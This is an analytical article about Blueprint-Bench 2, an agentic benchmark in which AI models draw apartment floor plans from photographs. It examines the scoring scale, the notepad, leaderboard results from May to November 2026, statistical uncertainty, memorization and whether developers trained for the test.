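Andon Labs released Blueprint-Bench 2 in May 2026, eight months after the first version. The task is still to draw floor plans of 50 apartments from about 20 photographs each, and the six measures keep their weights. But Andon Labs now tests only agents, has each one work through the apartments in sequence, and lets it keep notes. It also reports scores on a new scale. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 came first in the May results with 0.362, compared with a random baseline of 0 and a human baseline of 0.586.

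### Why only agents take part

In the first version, GPT-4o and Nano Banana scored badly because they broke the drawing rules. The second version admits only agents, which can fix such mistakes before submitting, so a low score is more likely to mean that the agent misunderstood the apartment. This change also removes the comparison between image generators and language models, which Petersson and colleagues had offered as one of the test's contributions.

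Agents are also easier to compare now. The two in the first version each ran in their own developer's software, so a difference between them could have come from the software rather than the model. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Andon Labs now runs the model in its own standard harness (the program that connects a model to its tools) and provides a notepad and coding tools.

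The two agents in the first version had gained little from their tools. Newer models gain much more on at least one related task, BenchCAD, in which a model sees several views of a machine part and writes code that rebuilds it in 3D. Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5 on 1,000 parts, scoring the overlap between the rebuilt part and the real one, where 1 is a perfect match. The model averaged 0.379 without tools and 0.650 when it could run its code and inspect the result. Tools probably help less with floor plans, because an agent drawing an apartment has no picture of the correct plan to check against, while a model in BenchCAD can compare its result with pictures of the finished part.

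### One long session and a notepad

According to Anthropic, an agent has to process all 50 apartments in one very long session. Models process text and images as units called tokens, and can take in only a limited number at once. In a different test, Anthropic capped images at 1,568 tokens each for one of its models. At that size, 1,000 photographs would take about 1.6 million tokens. Gemini 3.5 Flash accepts up to 1 million, according to Google DeepMind's official model card, *Gemini 3.5 Flash* (2026). Unless the photographs are much smaller, an agent can't hold every apartment's photographs at once, so it has to save anything it needs from the early ones in the notepad or a file.

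Andon Labs says agents can use the notepad to record strategies, common patterns and lessons learned. Notes about drawing would probably be the most reliably useful. After the first apartment, an agent could write down a script that draws each shared wall only once, so that corners have no gaps, and another that flood-fills each room from its red dot, as the scoring code does, to check for leaks. It could then reuse both scripts for the other 49 apartments instead of solving the formatting problem again each time.

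It could also record a method, such as listing the floor material in every photograph before drawing, because a strip of tile seen through a doorway can help identify the next room. Another method might be to note a typical door width and use it to estimate each room's size.

Notes about typical layouts are riskier. Andon Labs says the best models build up structured knowledge of these layouts and improve over time, but it doesn't describe giving agents any feedback between apartments. If they get none, an agent's note that bathrooms usually open off the hall is only its own conclusion, which may be wrong. An agent that misreads the first few apartments could then repeat the mistake in the rest.

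The test therefore measures learning across apartments as well as spatial reasoning. Two models that interpret photographs equally well could still score differently because one takes better notes. A model that becomes careless in long tasks, perhaps by reusing a faulty script or skipping photographs, would also lose points for reasons that have little to do with spatial reasoning.

The notepad also weakens the random baseline as a control. The blind guesses show what a model can draw using only general knowledge of apartments. By the fiftieth apartment, an agent may also know what is typical of this collection, such as how many rooms the apartments tend to have and where the hall usually ranks by size. It could then beat the baseline somewhat without looking at that apartment's photographs. A better control would give an agent its finished notes, withhold the photographs and score what it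 draws.

There is still a good case for the notepad. The person who drew the human baseline presumably remembered the first apartment while drawing the twelfth, so agents that started afresh with each apartment would have been at a disadvantage. Anyone using an AI system for physical work would also want it to improve with practice.

Nobody appears to have published a comparison of scores with and without the notepad, so its effect is unknown. Andon Labs could estimate it roughly by comparing scores on the first ten apartments with scores on the last ten in runs it has already done. It would then need to vary the order between runs, in case the later apartments are easier.

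Other evidence suggests that the effect in May may have been modest. In July, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported little evidence that models learned from experience in a benchmark where they repeatedly play the same complex board game, Earthborne Rangers. But a reusable drawing script is much easier to benefit from than a lesson about strategy, so the result may not apply to floor plans.

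### The new scale

Because blind guesses earn points too, Andon Labs now rescales the raw scores so that the random baseline is 0 and a perfect plan is 1:

normalized score = (raw score − random baseline) / (1 − random baseline)

If the result is below 0, the leaderboard shows 0.

The leaderboard doesn't show the random baseline's raw score, so this example uses an assumed value of 0.40. Plan A from the scoring example, which had every door in the right place but made the hall too large, had a raw score of 0.467. Its normalized score would be 0.067/0.60, or about 0.11. Plan B, which put the bathroom off the wrong room, had a raw score of 0.722 and would get a normalized score of about 0.54.

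Rescaling keeps the plans in the same order but changes the ratio between their scores. Plan B's raw score is about one and a half times Plan A's, but its normalized score is nearly five times Plan A's. A model with twice another's normalized score therefore beats blind guessing by twice as much, but doesn't necessarily get twice as many doors right.

Anyone who has both scores for a model above 0 can work out the real baseline by turning the formula around:

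random baseline = (raw score − normalized score) / (1 − normalized score)

Epoch AI keeps the raw scores in the data export that accompanies its chart, although the chart itself uses normalized ones.

Andon Labs shows negative results as 0, so a model at 0 could be slightly worse than the blind guesses or far worse. The cutoff seems to apply to a model's average score rather than to its score on each apartment. Otherwise, a model could average 0 only if it beat the blind guesses on none of the 50 apartments, which is unlikely given how much luck affects a blind guess.

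### Why scores from the two versions don't compare

A score of 0.36 in the second version may well be better than 0.47 in the first. If the baseline is 0.40, GPT-5.5's normalized score of 0.362 corresponds to a raw score of about 0.62.

Even with the scale converted, the two versions aren't comparable. The newer agents have a notepad and a different harness, and Andon Labs has changed how it treats rotated plans. The rotation change can only raise raw scores, including those of blind guesses, and Andon Labs doesn't say whether it recalculated the baseline. The error bars now show the standard error (the uncertainty in the average), which is much smaller than the standard deviation shown before.

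None of the models in the September paper appears on the second version's leaderboard, which makes it harder to separate the effect of these changes from real progress. Only the human entry, which covers 12 apartments, appears in both.

### Rotated and mirrored plans

An agent no longer loses points for drawing a correct plan on its side, because Andon Labs now matches plans under D4 symmetry, which covers rotations of 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees and the mirror image of each. The code presumably compares the drawing with the true plan in all eight positions and keeps the best result.

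This affects the score very little, because only the mix of horizontal and vertical doors depends on the plan's orientation, and that mix has a weight of 5%.

Even for that measure, the eight positions give only two different results. If the true plan has three horizontal doors and one vertical one, a quarter turn or a reflection across a diagonal swaps the two numbers. A half turn, or a reflection from left to right or top to bottom, leaves them unchanged. The code therefore has to compare only the original mix and the swapped one.

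An agent can draw the mirror image of an apartment and still get a perfect score. Allowing for rotation is fair because a rotated plan still describes the same apartment, but mirroring changes the layout. If the kitchen is on your left as you walk down the hall toward the living room, a mirrored plan puts it on your right, and rotating the plan won't fix that. The photographs usually contain enough information to tell the two layouts apart, because a picture taken from the hall shows which side the kitchen door is on.

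The measures in the first version couldn't detect a mirror image either, so D4 matching didn't create this problem. If Andon Labs matched only the four rotations, every score would stay the same. To penalize mirrored plans, it would have to add a measure that uses the positions of rooms, such as the clockwise order of the doors around the hall.

### The May results

By May 24, the leaderboard had 12 models, with GPT-5.5 first, according to The Aggregate Digest's *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026), a daily newsletter that listed the test as new. The table shows the six models that Google DeepMind included in its model card that month, along with the human baseline. The last column again assumes a random baseline of 0.40.

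| Model | Developer | Normalized score | Approximate raw score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human (12 apartments) | | 0.586 | 0.75 |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0.362 | 0.62 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | Google DeepMind | 0.336 | 0.60 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google DeepMind | 0.265 | 0.56 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Anthropic | 0.245 | 0.55 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Anthropic | 0.067 | 0.44 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Google DeepMind | 0 | 0.40 or less |

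GPT-5.5 scored about 62% of the way from blind guessing to the human score. Gemini 3 Flash scored 0, meaning it did no better with the photographs than models that drew typical apartments without seeing any. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, a Google model for controlling robots, also has a score of 0 on the leaderboard.

In its summary, Andon Labs names GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 as the top three, so the summary was evidently written before Gemini 3.5 Flash joined the leaderboard. Andon Labs says these three did significantly better than the rest and that their low variance indicates consistent spatial reasoning.

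The second part of that claim is doubtful, because a model can be consistent either by reasoning well about space or by reusing a reliable script. The notepad also makes the variance harder to interpret, because the 50 apartments in a run are no longer independent. If an agent saves a faulty script after the first apartment, the fault can lower its score on all the others. A standard error that treats the 50 apartments as separate would be too small, and only repeated runs of the whole test would show the real uncertainty. Andon Labs doesn't say in its description of its method how many runs each score is based on.

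Gaps as wide as the one between Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 are probably real. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 are only 0.02 apart, so their order is much less certain.

Newer models didn't always do better. Andon Labs' *Learnings from testing Claude Opus 4.8* (2026), a social media post from late May, reported that the model did worse on the floor plans than its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.7. The leaderboard lists Opus 4.8 at 0.145 and Opus 4.7 at 0.245. The post also reported that Opus 4.8 did much worse on Vending-Bench, another long task, which makes an explanation specific to floor plans less convincing. Weaker performance over long sessions could account for both results.

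### What separated the models

Andon Labs found that all the models scored about 90% on the number of rooms. They differed mainly in Jaccard similarity, which measures how well they connected the right rooms.

The room count helps to rule out missing red dots as the reason for the low scores. The scoring code finds rooms by these dots, so a model that left out many of them, as GPT-4o had done, couldn't have reached 90%. The weaker models of May 2026 must have marked most of their rooms correctly, but they could still have drawn doors that the code couldn't read, or left gaps in walls that distorted the room sizes.

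An agent can score 90% on room count and still make frequent mistakes. Andon Labs doesn't define the measure, but one natural way to calculate it is to compare the number of rooms drawn with the actual number and divide the smaller by the larger. Drawing four rooms instead of five would then score 80%, so an agent could average 90% while missing a room in half of all five-room apartments. Missing a room can also greatly lower the score for links, but this can't explain much of the difference between the models, as they all did about equally well on room count.

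GPT-5.5 links rooms much more accurately than Claude Sonnet 4.6. If the baseline is 0.40, their raw scores are about 0.18 apart. Jaccard similarity makes up half the score, so if it accounted for the whole gap, GPT-5.5's average Jaccard similarity would be about 0.35 higher. In an apartment with four doors, that is roughly the difference between getting three right and getting one or two. The real difference is probably somewhat smaller, since a model that connects rooms correctly also tends to do better on the number of doors per room.

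However, as Plan A showed, a model can get a low Jaccard similarity even if it understood the doors. The weaker models may have misjudged sizes, connections or both. Andon Labs could find out by pairing the rooms in whatever way matches the most connections and then rescoring them. If the weaker models then scored about as well as the stronger ones, size would be their main problem.

Google DeepMind's model card also reports scores on MMMU-Pro, a test of questions about images. Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.5 both scored 81.2% on it, but on Blueprint-Bench 2 Gemini 3 Flash scored 0 and GPT-5.5 came first. This supports Petersson and colleagues' argument that the difficulty lies in combining the photographs rather than understanding each one.

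It could also lie in working as an agent. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6, the two lowest models in the table, also scored lowest of the six on MCP Atlas, which tests using software tools over many steps, and on OSWorld-Verified, which tests using a computer. But they scored lowest on the abstract puzzles of ARC-AGI-2 too. With only six models, and the same two at the bottom each time, the scores can't show whether reasoning or skill with tools matters more.

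### Google adopts the test

Google almost immediately included Blueprint-Bench 2 results in its comparison table for the May 19 launch of Gemini 3.5 Flash. Neowin's *Google announces Gemini 3.5 Flash, its "strongest" coding model yet* (2026) reproduces the table. The model card lists the test under "Agentic spatial reasoning", which fits the second version better than "spatial reasoning" alone.

The choice let Google show a large improvement, even though GPT-5.5 scored higher. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 33.6% on Blueprint-Bench 2, up from 0 for Gemini 3 Flash, the model it was built on. It also beat Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had scored 26.5%. On MMMU-Pro, Gemini 3.5 Flash improved on Gemini 3 Flash by only 2.4 percentage points.

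A score of 33.6% means that the model's average was about a third of the way from blind guessing to perfect plans, not that the model drew a third of the floor plans correctly or found a third of the doors.

Google's *Model Evaluation* (2026), the methodology note for the model card, says that Google's figures come from Andon Labs' public leaderboard, so they aren't an independent check of the results either. Google ran its own models on several other tests in the same table, including MMMU-Pro. Andon Labs must have tested Gemini 3.5 Flash by the day it launched, so Google probably gave the company early access, although that doesn't show whether Google paid for the work.

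## June to November 2026: how models reached and passed the human score

The best score on Blueprint-Bench 2 rose from 0.362 in May 2026 to 0.586 in late October, when Google's Gemini 4 Carbon matched the human baseline. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra passed it in November. Models clearly draw better floor plans than they did in the spring, but it is much less certain that they draw better ones than people do, because the human score comes from only 12 apartments and may reflect a different kind of mistake from those models make.

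### The order of the records

When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on June 9, it reported the model's Blueprint-Bench 2 result in the system card, along with results from two other tests it had not reported before (Anthropic, 2026). It argued that all three tests were closer to professional work than its usual tests of reading charts and screens. The model scored 0.386 when Andon Labs ran it at maximum effort, the setting that allows the most reasoning. Anthropic called this state of the art, although the lead over GPT-5.5 was only 0.024, and noted that every model was still well below the human score.

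The record rose little over the summer, when Claude Fable 5.1 reached 0.419. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* compares that model with GPT-6 Astra on other tests, so Fable 5.1 was already out when OpenAI launched Astra in September. Astra scored 0.497. Claude Opus 5.5, which Gallagher also dates to September, scored 0.512. On September 30, Kavukcuoglu (2026) announced Google's next large model in *Gemini 4 Argon*. That model scored 0.544. The record rose by 0.125 in about a month, nearly four times as much as over the summer.

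Gemini 4 Carbon followed on October 28, when Google announced it in *Gemini 4 Carbon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026). Google at first gave access only to selected cybersecurity defenders, according to *Google unveils Gemini 4 Carbon, retaking the world's no. 1 spot* (Franzen, 2026), published that day. Carbon's score was already on Andon Labs' leaderboard, so Google must have let Andon Labs test the model early. Google made the model generally available on November 10, as announced in *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026).

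In November, Claude Fable 5.2 reached 0.566, and Andon Labs ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first and GPT-6.2 Sol third. Astra's first place means it scored above 0.586, but the ranking doesn't show by how much. GPT-6.2 Sol must have scored at least 0.544, because a lower score would have put it behind Argon. That is at least 0.175 higher than GPT-6 Sol's 0.369. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents GPT-6.2 Sol as the efficient model for everyday work rather than the one for the hardest projects.

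| Model | Developer | Released or announced in 2026 | Normalized score | Share of the human score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | By May | 0.362 | 62% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | June 9 | 0.386 | 66% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | Between June and September | 0.419 | 72% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | September | 0.497 | 85% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | September | 0.512 | 87% |
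| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | September 30 | 0.544 | 93% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | October 28 | 0.586 | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | November | 0.566 | 97% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | November | Above 0.586 | Over 100% |

### A trend line through the record-holders

Andon Labs plots each model's score against its release date and fits a straight line through the frontier models that set records. In late October, the line had a slope of 0.04 a month and an R² of 0.85, meaning that release date accounted for 85% of the variation in the record scores.

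The slope agrees with the table. Fable 5 and Carbon are 0.200 points and about 4.6 months apart, or 0.043 points a month. A line through Carbon with a slope of 0.04 would reach 0 in August 2025, close to when Petersson and colleagues tested the first version and found most systems no better than blind guessing. The two versions aren't strictly comparable, but the rate may well have held for more than a year. The same line would put a model released in mid-November at about 0.61, so even a modest lead for GPT-6.2 Astra would fit the trend.

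The close fit is less impressive than it looks, because record scores can only rise. Someone who rolls a die repeatedly and writes down each new high might get 2, 4, 5 and then 6. A rising line would fit those numbers well, even though the odds were the same on every roll. The line also leaves out most of the models Andon Labs tested. By late October the leaderboard had 34 models, and only nine had beaten GPT-5.5's score from May.

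Following each family of models from one version to the next gives a fairer picture, since it includes the failures.

| Family | Scores of successive versions on the leaderboard |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 4.7: 0.245; 4.8: 0.145; 5: 0.304; 5.5: 0.512 |
| Claude Sonnet | 4.6: 0.067; 5: 0.249; 5.5: 0.393 |
| Claude Haiku | 4.5: 0; 5.5: 0.330 |
| Gemini Flash | 3: 0; 3.5: 0.336; 3.6: 0.312; 3.8: 0.386 |
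| Grok | 4.20: 0; 4.3: 0; 4.5: 0.273; 4.6: 0.332; 4.7: 0.325 |
| GPT Sol | 5.6: 0.336; 6: 0.369 |
| GPT Luna | 5.6: 0.226; 6: 0.312 |
| Kimi | K2.6: 0.039; K3: 0.295 |

Scores rose in 12 of the 16 steps from one model version to the next, fell in three and stayed at 0 in one. Two of the declines, in Gemini Flash and Grok, were tiny. The improvement therefore does not come only from looking at the top-scoring models.

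Some apparent setbacks come from comparing models of different classes. Claude Opus 5, released in late July, scored 0.304, well below the older Fable 5. When Anthropic released Opus 5, it said the model was not more capable overall than Fable 5.

The drop from Claude Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 is harder to explain. Opus 4.8 may be generally weak in long sessions, since it also did much worse than Opus 4.7 on Vending-Bench, but Fable 5's results make that explanation less likely. According to Anthropic, Fable 5 finished its best run of Vending-Bench 2, in which models run a simulated business for a year, with $5,680, slightly less than Opus 4.8's $5,787. Yet Fable 5 scored 0.386 on floor plans for 50 apartments, while Opus 4.8 scored 0.145.

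Note-taking may explain more of the difference. When Anthropic had models play Slay the Spire, a card game that players restart many times, access to a file for lasting notes improved Fable 5's performance three times more than Opus 4.8's. Fable 5 probably also gains more from the notepad in Blueprint-Bench 2. OpenAI worked on the same skill, and with GPT-6 Astra it introduced a way for its coding agent Codex to keep notes when a session grows too long for the model to take in at once. Some of the rise in scores since June may therefore come from agents learning more from one apartment to the next, and their understanding of any single apartment may have improved less than the scores suggest.

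If the trend continued from Carbon's score, a model would draw perfect plans in about September 2027. Progress will probably slow before then, because the remaining points are likely to be harder to gain. The person who drew the human baseline in 2025 lost points mainly on room size, and it is often impossible to tell from photographs which of two similar rooms is larger.

### How large a gap has to be

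Epoch AI's data export includes the standard errors of the raw scores. A rough calculation with an assumed spread suggests which gaps could matter.

Suppose a model's normalized scores vary across apartments with a standard deviation of 0.25. This is plausible, because Plan A and Plan B in the five-room example each contained one mistake but scored about 0.11 and 0.54. The standard error of a model's average over 50 apartments would then be 0.25/√50, or about 0.035, and the standard error of the difference between two models' averages would be √2 times that, or about 0.05. By the usual rule of thumb, luck is an unlikely explanation for a gap of at least twice its standard error, which here is about 0.10.

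By that standard, Carbon's lead of 0.042 over Argon could easily be luck, and so could the 0.024 by which Fable 5 beat GPT-5.5's record. Carbon's lead of 0.089 over GPT-6 Astra and the drop of 0.100 from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 are borderline. The rise of 0.200 from Fable 5 to Carbon is much too large to put down to luck.

The true threshold could be lower, because every model draws the same apartments. A difficult apartment lowers all the scores, and comparing two models apartment by apartment would remove that shared variation. The threshold could also be higher, because a bad note early in a session can spoil many later plans. Either way, small differences near the top deserve little weight. When several models are close together, the top score is probably a little too high, because the model in first place is likely to have had some luck.

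### Open-weight and smaller models

Kimi K2.6 and Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, are open-weight models, so anyone can download and run them. K2.6 scored 0.039, barely better than blind guessing. K3 scored 0.295, slightly more than GPT-5.4 (0.271) and Gemini 3.1 Pro (0.265) but half as much as Carbon. On a trend line that rises 0.04 a month and passes through Carbon's score, 0.295 corresponds to about March 2026, so the best open-weight score in late October was roughly seven months behind the record.

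Some smaller closed models did better than K3. Claude Haiku 5.5, one of Anthropic's small, cheap models, scored 0.330, close to the best score of any model in May. Its predecessor on the leaderboard, Haiku 4.5, had scored 0.

Open weights would help outside researchers check what the benchmark measures. They could run Kimi K3 on the apartments Andon Labs has made public, with and without the notepad, and know that the model hadn't changed between runs. The public sample is small, so the result would be noisy, but it would be the first evidence of how much the notes contribute.

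### What "better than people" would require

GPT-6.2 Astra's average score over 50 apartments is higher than the average score of the human-drawn plans for 12 apartments. This is a much weaker claim than saying that the model exceeds people.

Assuming the same spread as before, the standard error of the person's average over 12 apartments is 0.25/√12, or about 0.07. Including the uncertainty in a model's own score, the standard error of the difference between the human and model scores is about 0.08. A model would have to lead by about 0.16, scoring around 0.75, for luck to be an unlikely explanation. Models may also have passed the real human average before October, if the person did unusually well on those 12 apartments.

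The 12 apartments may also be easier or harder than the other 38. In 2025, Petersson and colleagues dealt with this by comparing the person with the models on the same 12. Andon Labs could do the same without new tests by averaging Carbon's and Astra's scores on those apartments.

The human score also depends on the random baseline, and blind guesses may do better on some apartments than on others. Andon Labs doesn't say whether it normalized the human score with the baseline for the 12 apartments or for all 50. If it used a baseline of 0.40 for all 50, for example, the human raw score was about 0.75. If blind guesses averaged 0.45 on the 12 apartments, normalizing with that figure instead would lower the human score from 0.586 to about 0.55, a drop nearly as large as the gap between Carbon and Argon.

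Andon Labs also doesn't say whether the 2026 human score comes from the drawings made in 2025. It probably does, since both tests used 12 apartments. Anyone with the random baseline could check by converting 0.586 back to a raw score and comparing it with the human score charted in the 2025 paper. The weights haven't changed, and the new treatment of rotated plans can add at most 0.05, so a larger difference would mean that Andon Labs used new drawings or changed something else in the scoring.

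A model can match a person's total on the same apartment while making quite different mistakes. In the five-room example, assuming a baseline of 0.40, a person who gets every door right but draws the bedroom larger than the living room has a normalized score of 0.56. An agent that gets every size right but puts the bathroom off the bedroom, as in Plan B, scores 0.54. They would look almost equal on the leaderboard, but a visitor could find the bathroom using the person's plan, while the agent's plan would send them to the bedroom, which has no door to it.

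If the person connected every room correctly, nearly all their missing points came from size mistakes. Carbon lost the same total for wrong sizes and wrong doors combined, so it can't be much worse than the person at judging size, provided the 12 apartments are typical. If it got more than a few doors wrong, it must have judged sizes better. This is quite plausible, since an agent can estimate each room's dimensions from door widths or floor tiles and compare the numbers, while a person may just go by eye.

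The room and door counts would be the quickest way to tell these possibilities apart. A person who connects every room correctly must score 100% on both. In May the models averaged about 90% on the number of rooms, so they made at least one kind of mistake that the person avoided. If GPT-6.2 Astra still miscounts rooms, its plans contain errors that the person's didn't.

Jaccard similarity, as currently calculated, can't show whether a model has outdone the person, because it mixes room size with connections. Andon Labs would have to publish two versions of the score for the same 12 apartments, one with rooms named by size and one with rooms paired in whatever way matches the most links. The person would score 1 on the second version if the drawings are those from 2025. A model that also scored close to 1 on that version, and beat the person on the first, would have a good claim to have outdone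 that person. Showing that a model outdoes people in general would require scores from more than one person.

### Could the models have memorized the plans?

The true plans come from property listings, so a model's training data may include both the photographs and the plan for some of the 50 apartments. Anthropic, for instance, trained Fable 5 partly on public information from the internet, including pages that its crawler ClaudeBot collects. Andon Labs can keep its own files private, but it can't remove the original listings or the copies on other sites.

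Memory would help only if the model recognized the apartment from its photographs, recalled a plan that may have appeared only once in its training data, and redrew it with the right doors. A model that did this would score close to perfect on that apartment.

Suppose Carbon were no better than Fable 5 on unfamiliar apartments, averaging 0.386, and drew perfect plans for the apartments whose plans it had memorized. To average 0.586 overall, it would have to have memorized about 16 of the 50 plans, which seems very unlikely. Listings were also on the web when developers trained the weaker models of 2025, so that alone doesn't explain why scores rose a year later.

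Remembering some plans could still have added a few hundredths to a model's score, enough to change the order at the top. Scores for individual apartments would help show whether this happened, because a model that remembered some plans would have a handful of nearly perfect results among many ordinary ones. Petersson and colleagues charted every apartment separately in their 2025 paper, but the leaderboard for the second version gives only averages. A better check would be to photograph a dozen homes never listed online and see whether the models' scores fall.

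If a model trained on listings for apartments outside the test, with thousands of photographs paired with plans, it would have learned the skill itself, and its score would be a valid measure of that skill. But Andon Labs chose the task because it was far from what models are trained on, and that would no longer be true for this model.

### Training for a test that companies advertise

Developers now have a commercial reason to do well on Blueprint-Bench 2. Google and Anthropic used it in the spring, and Google DeepMind included it again in its comparison table for Gemini 4. It is one of only two tests listed under "Multimodal understanding", and Carbon leads on both. The table shows Carbon's 58.6% and the scores of four other models, but not the human score.

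A developer could train for the test fairly easily. It could design apartments in 3D software, produce 20 realistic pictures of each, and take the true floor plan from the same file. The drawing rules and code that Petersson and colleagues published would let it score every attempt automatically. It could then train a model on as many invented apartments as it could afford, using reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat whatever earned a high score.

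Keeping most of the test data private doesn't prevent this kind of practice. The privacy is also incomplete, because Andon Labs has to send the photographs to the developer's servers to test a model that runs only there. Anthropic keeps all traffic on Fable 5 and similar models for 30 days and promises not to train new Claude models on it. Outsiders have to trust such promises, although a developer that broke them would have only the photographs, not the true plans.

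Argon's result is the best reason to suspect that Google trained for the test. Argon beat GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 on floor plans, although it scored well below them on the general index from Artificial Analysis that Google DeepMind reproduces (50, compared with 57 for Astra and 58 for Opus).

But Argon was also ahead of them on other tests that draw on similar skills. It narrowly led on Chartography, the other test in Google's multimodal category. On GraphWalks, where a model must trace links through a network described in a very long text, it scored 84.2%, against 71.8% for Astra and 66.8% for Opus 5.5. An agent working through 50 apartments must interpret images and keep track of a lot of information, so strength in these areas could explain Argon's floor plans even if it had no special training for the task.

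The results from Google's smaller models are also evidence against a deliberate effort to train for the test. In May, Google advertised Gemini 3.5 Flash's score of 0.336, but the next version, Gemini 3.6 Flash, scored 0.312. The drop is small enough to be luck, but a company training hard for the test would expect its next model to improve.

OpenAI's results are stronger evidence. Its announcement of GPT-6 Astra gives dozens of test scores but omits Blueprint-Bench 2, where Astra's 0.497 beat every model in the comparison. If OpenAI had trained for the test, it would probably have reported that result. OpenAI did report scores on BenchCAD, the test of rebuilding machine parts from pictures, where Astra scored 95.9% and GPT-5.6 Sol 83.3%. Astra therefore improved both on floor plans and on another task that turns pictures into precise drawings.

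Training for the test could still have helped particular models, but it does not explain well why scores rose across five developers. Broader training in spatial tasks is a more likely cause. Google DeepMind quotes a customer that uses Gemini 4 to turn everyday video into 3D scenes, and the company also has a version of Argon for robotics. Developers with such uses in mind have good reason to train models on rooms and layouts, regardless of Blueprint-Bench.

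Andon Labs could tell narrow practice from broader skill by asking the same agents, with the same photographs, which rooms lie to the left of someone walking down the hall from the front door. A model that had worked out the apartment's layout should be able to answer. One that had mostly practiced producing graphs for the scoring code might not, because the current score doesn't depend on left and right.

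## What other spatial tests of 2025 and 2026 show

Models also improved sharply in 2026 on tests of furniture assembly, technical drawing and robot control. Developers can't have achieved all of this by training for Blueprint-Bench 2, so the rise in floor-plan scores probably reflects a wider gain. The gain is uneven. The best models can usually find the mistake in wrongly assembled furniture and can walk a simulated robot across a room, but they still misread simple pictures and can't reliably load a dishwasher.

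### Seeing small details

An agent that overlooks a strip of tile beyond a doorway can't use it to work out that two rooms connect. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tests this kind of perception and other elementary skills with 544 prompts that most people find easy. One task is to count the coffee mugs at the front of an image that have no steam rising from them.

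Google researchers arranged the prompts in families of four close variants and ran them repeatedly on 18 models. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, but averaged only 85.8% when they had to be consistently right across repeated runs and all the variants in a family. GPT-6.2 Astra did best at 92.4%, according to Faisal (2026) in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*. Visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with visual perception than with text.

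Small error rates add up over an apartment. Suppose a floor plan depends on 20 visual details, one in each photograph, and a model reads each correctly 97% of the time. If the errors are independent, the model reads all 20 correctly in only 54% of apartments (0.97^20). In the other 46%, it would start from at least one false observation, even if its spatial reasoning were perfect.

The real effect is probably smaller. Kelly and colleagues built the exam from questions that at least one of five models got wrong at least once in four tries, so the questions are harder for models than interpreting an ordinary picture of a kitchen. The models also had to give a single answer without tools, whereas an agent can enlarge part of a photograph or look for the same door in another.

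However, some of the mistakes that the best models still make on Blueprint-Bench 2 may come from misreading individual photographs rather than from failing to combine them. Photographs are a familiar kind of input for models, but models sometimes misread them.

### Matching one view with another

Epoch AI's Furniture Assembly Benchmark comes closer to fitting photographs together. A model gets a photograph of a deliberately misassembled piece of IKEA furniture and must compare it with the instruction manual to find the mistake, such as a bracket that faces the wrong way. According to gen-ai.news' *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now tell you exactly where you screwed up* (2026), GPT-6 Astra found the mistake about 80% of the time in September 2026, compared with 28% for the best model of November 2025.

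The test has only 60 photographs, according to DoNews' *GPT-6 Astra在宜家家具组装测试中达80%准确率*, an automatically generated news brief. At that size, the best result rose from about 17 correct answers to 48. The standard error is about 6 percentage points for the earlier score and 5 for the later one, so luck can't plausibly explain a rise of 52 points.

The furniture test and Blueprint-Bench 2 both require a model to recognize the same thing from different angles. The manual shows a shelf as a line drawing from one side, while the photograph may show it from another, and two apartment photographs may show the same doorway from opposite rooms. But the furniture test, like BenchCAD, gives the model a correct version to compare against, so a model could be good at finding furniture mistakes and still draw poor floor plans.

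DoNews puts the open-weight model Kimi K3 about seven months behind the leaders on the furniture test, and the trend line for floor plans gives the same gap. Both figures are rough, but if the leaders owed their floor-plan scores mainly to special practice, one would expect Kimi K3 to be further behind on floor plans than on furniture.

An older generation of models did badly on *Flat-Pack Bench* (Chetan, Cai and colleagues, 2026), a set of multiple-choice questions about videos of people assembling furniture. Some questions required a model to track one part as it moved through the video, which resembles recognizing the same bedroom in two photographs. Others were about which parts were connected at the end, much as the connectivity graph records which rooms are connected.

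People answered more than 94% of these questions correctly and the best model about 41%, according to *AI Is Worse Than Humans At Putting Furniture Together*, a summary by the radio station 101.5 The Fox. The two dozen models tested included GPT-5, which had also done far worse than a person on the first version of Blueprint-Bench. The weakness that Petersson and colleagues found in September 2025 was therefore not unique to their scoring code. According to an Epoch AI essay, visual and spatial reasoning also lagged behind reasoning about text but was improving rapidly.

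### Drawing a layout that is already known

One of the control experiments missing from the 2025 results would give a model the layout, so that the model only had to draw it. Gallagher's trial of 13 models comes close to that experiment.

Gallagher gave each model rough sketches of a simple house and, as an example of the format, a complete set of construction drawings for a different house. An experienced drafter could have produced a full set for the simple house from those sketches. Every model released before September 2026 made significant errors in the basic layout of the floor plans. Claude Opus 5.5, released on September 22, produced a set that Gallagher considered good enough for a building permit, and it was the only model to draw the roof's two slopes correctly.

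The comparison between the finished sets unfairly favors Opus 5.5. Gallagher gave it the most feedback, including two rounds of marked-up drawings, because its first draft was the best, and he gave the weakest models none. He also used only one house and judged the drawings himself. But feedback can't explain why Opus 5.5 got the roof shape right, because the correct shape was already in its first draft.

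The trial's results match the floor-plan scores in two ways. The top score on Blueprint-Bench 2 also rose much faster in September than over the summer. Grok 4.7, the one September model whose drawings Gallagher found generally weak, scored 0.325 on the benchmark, compared with 0.512 for Opus 5.5.

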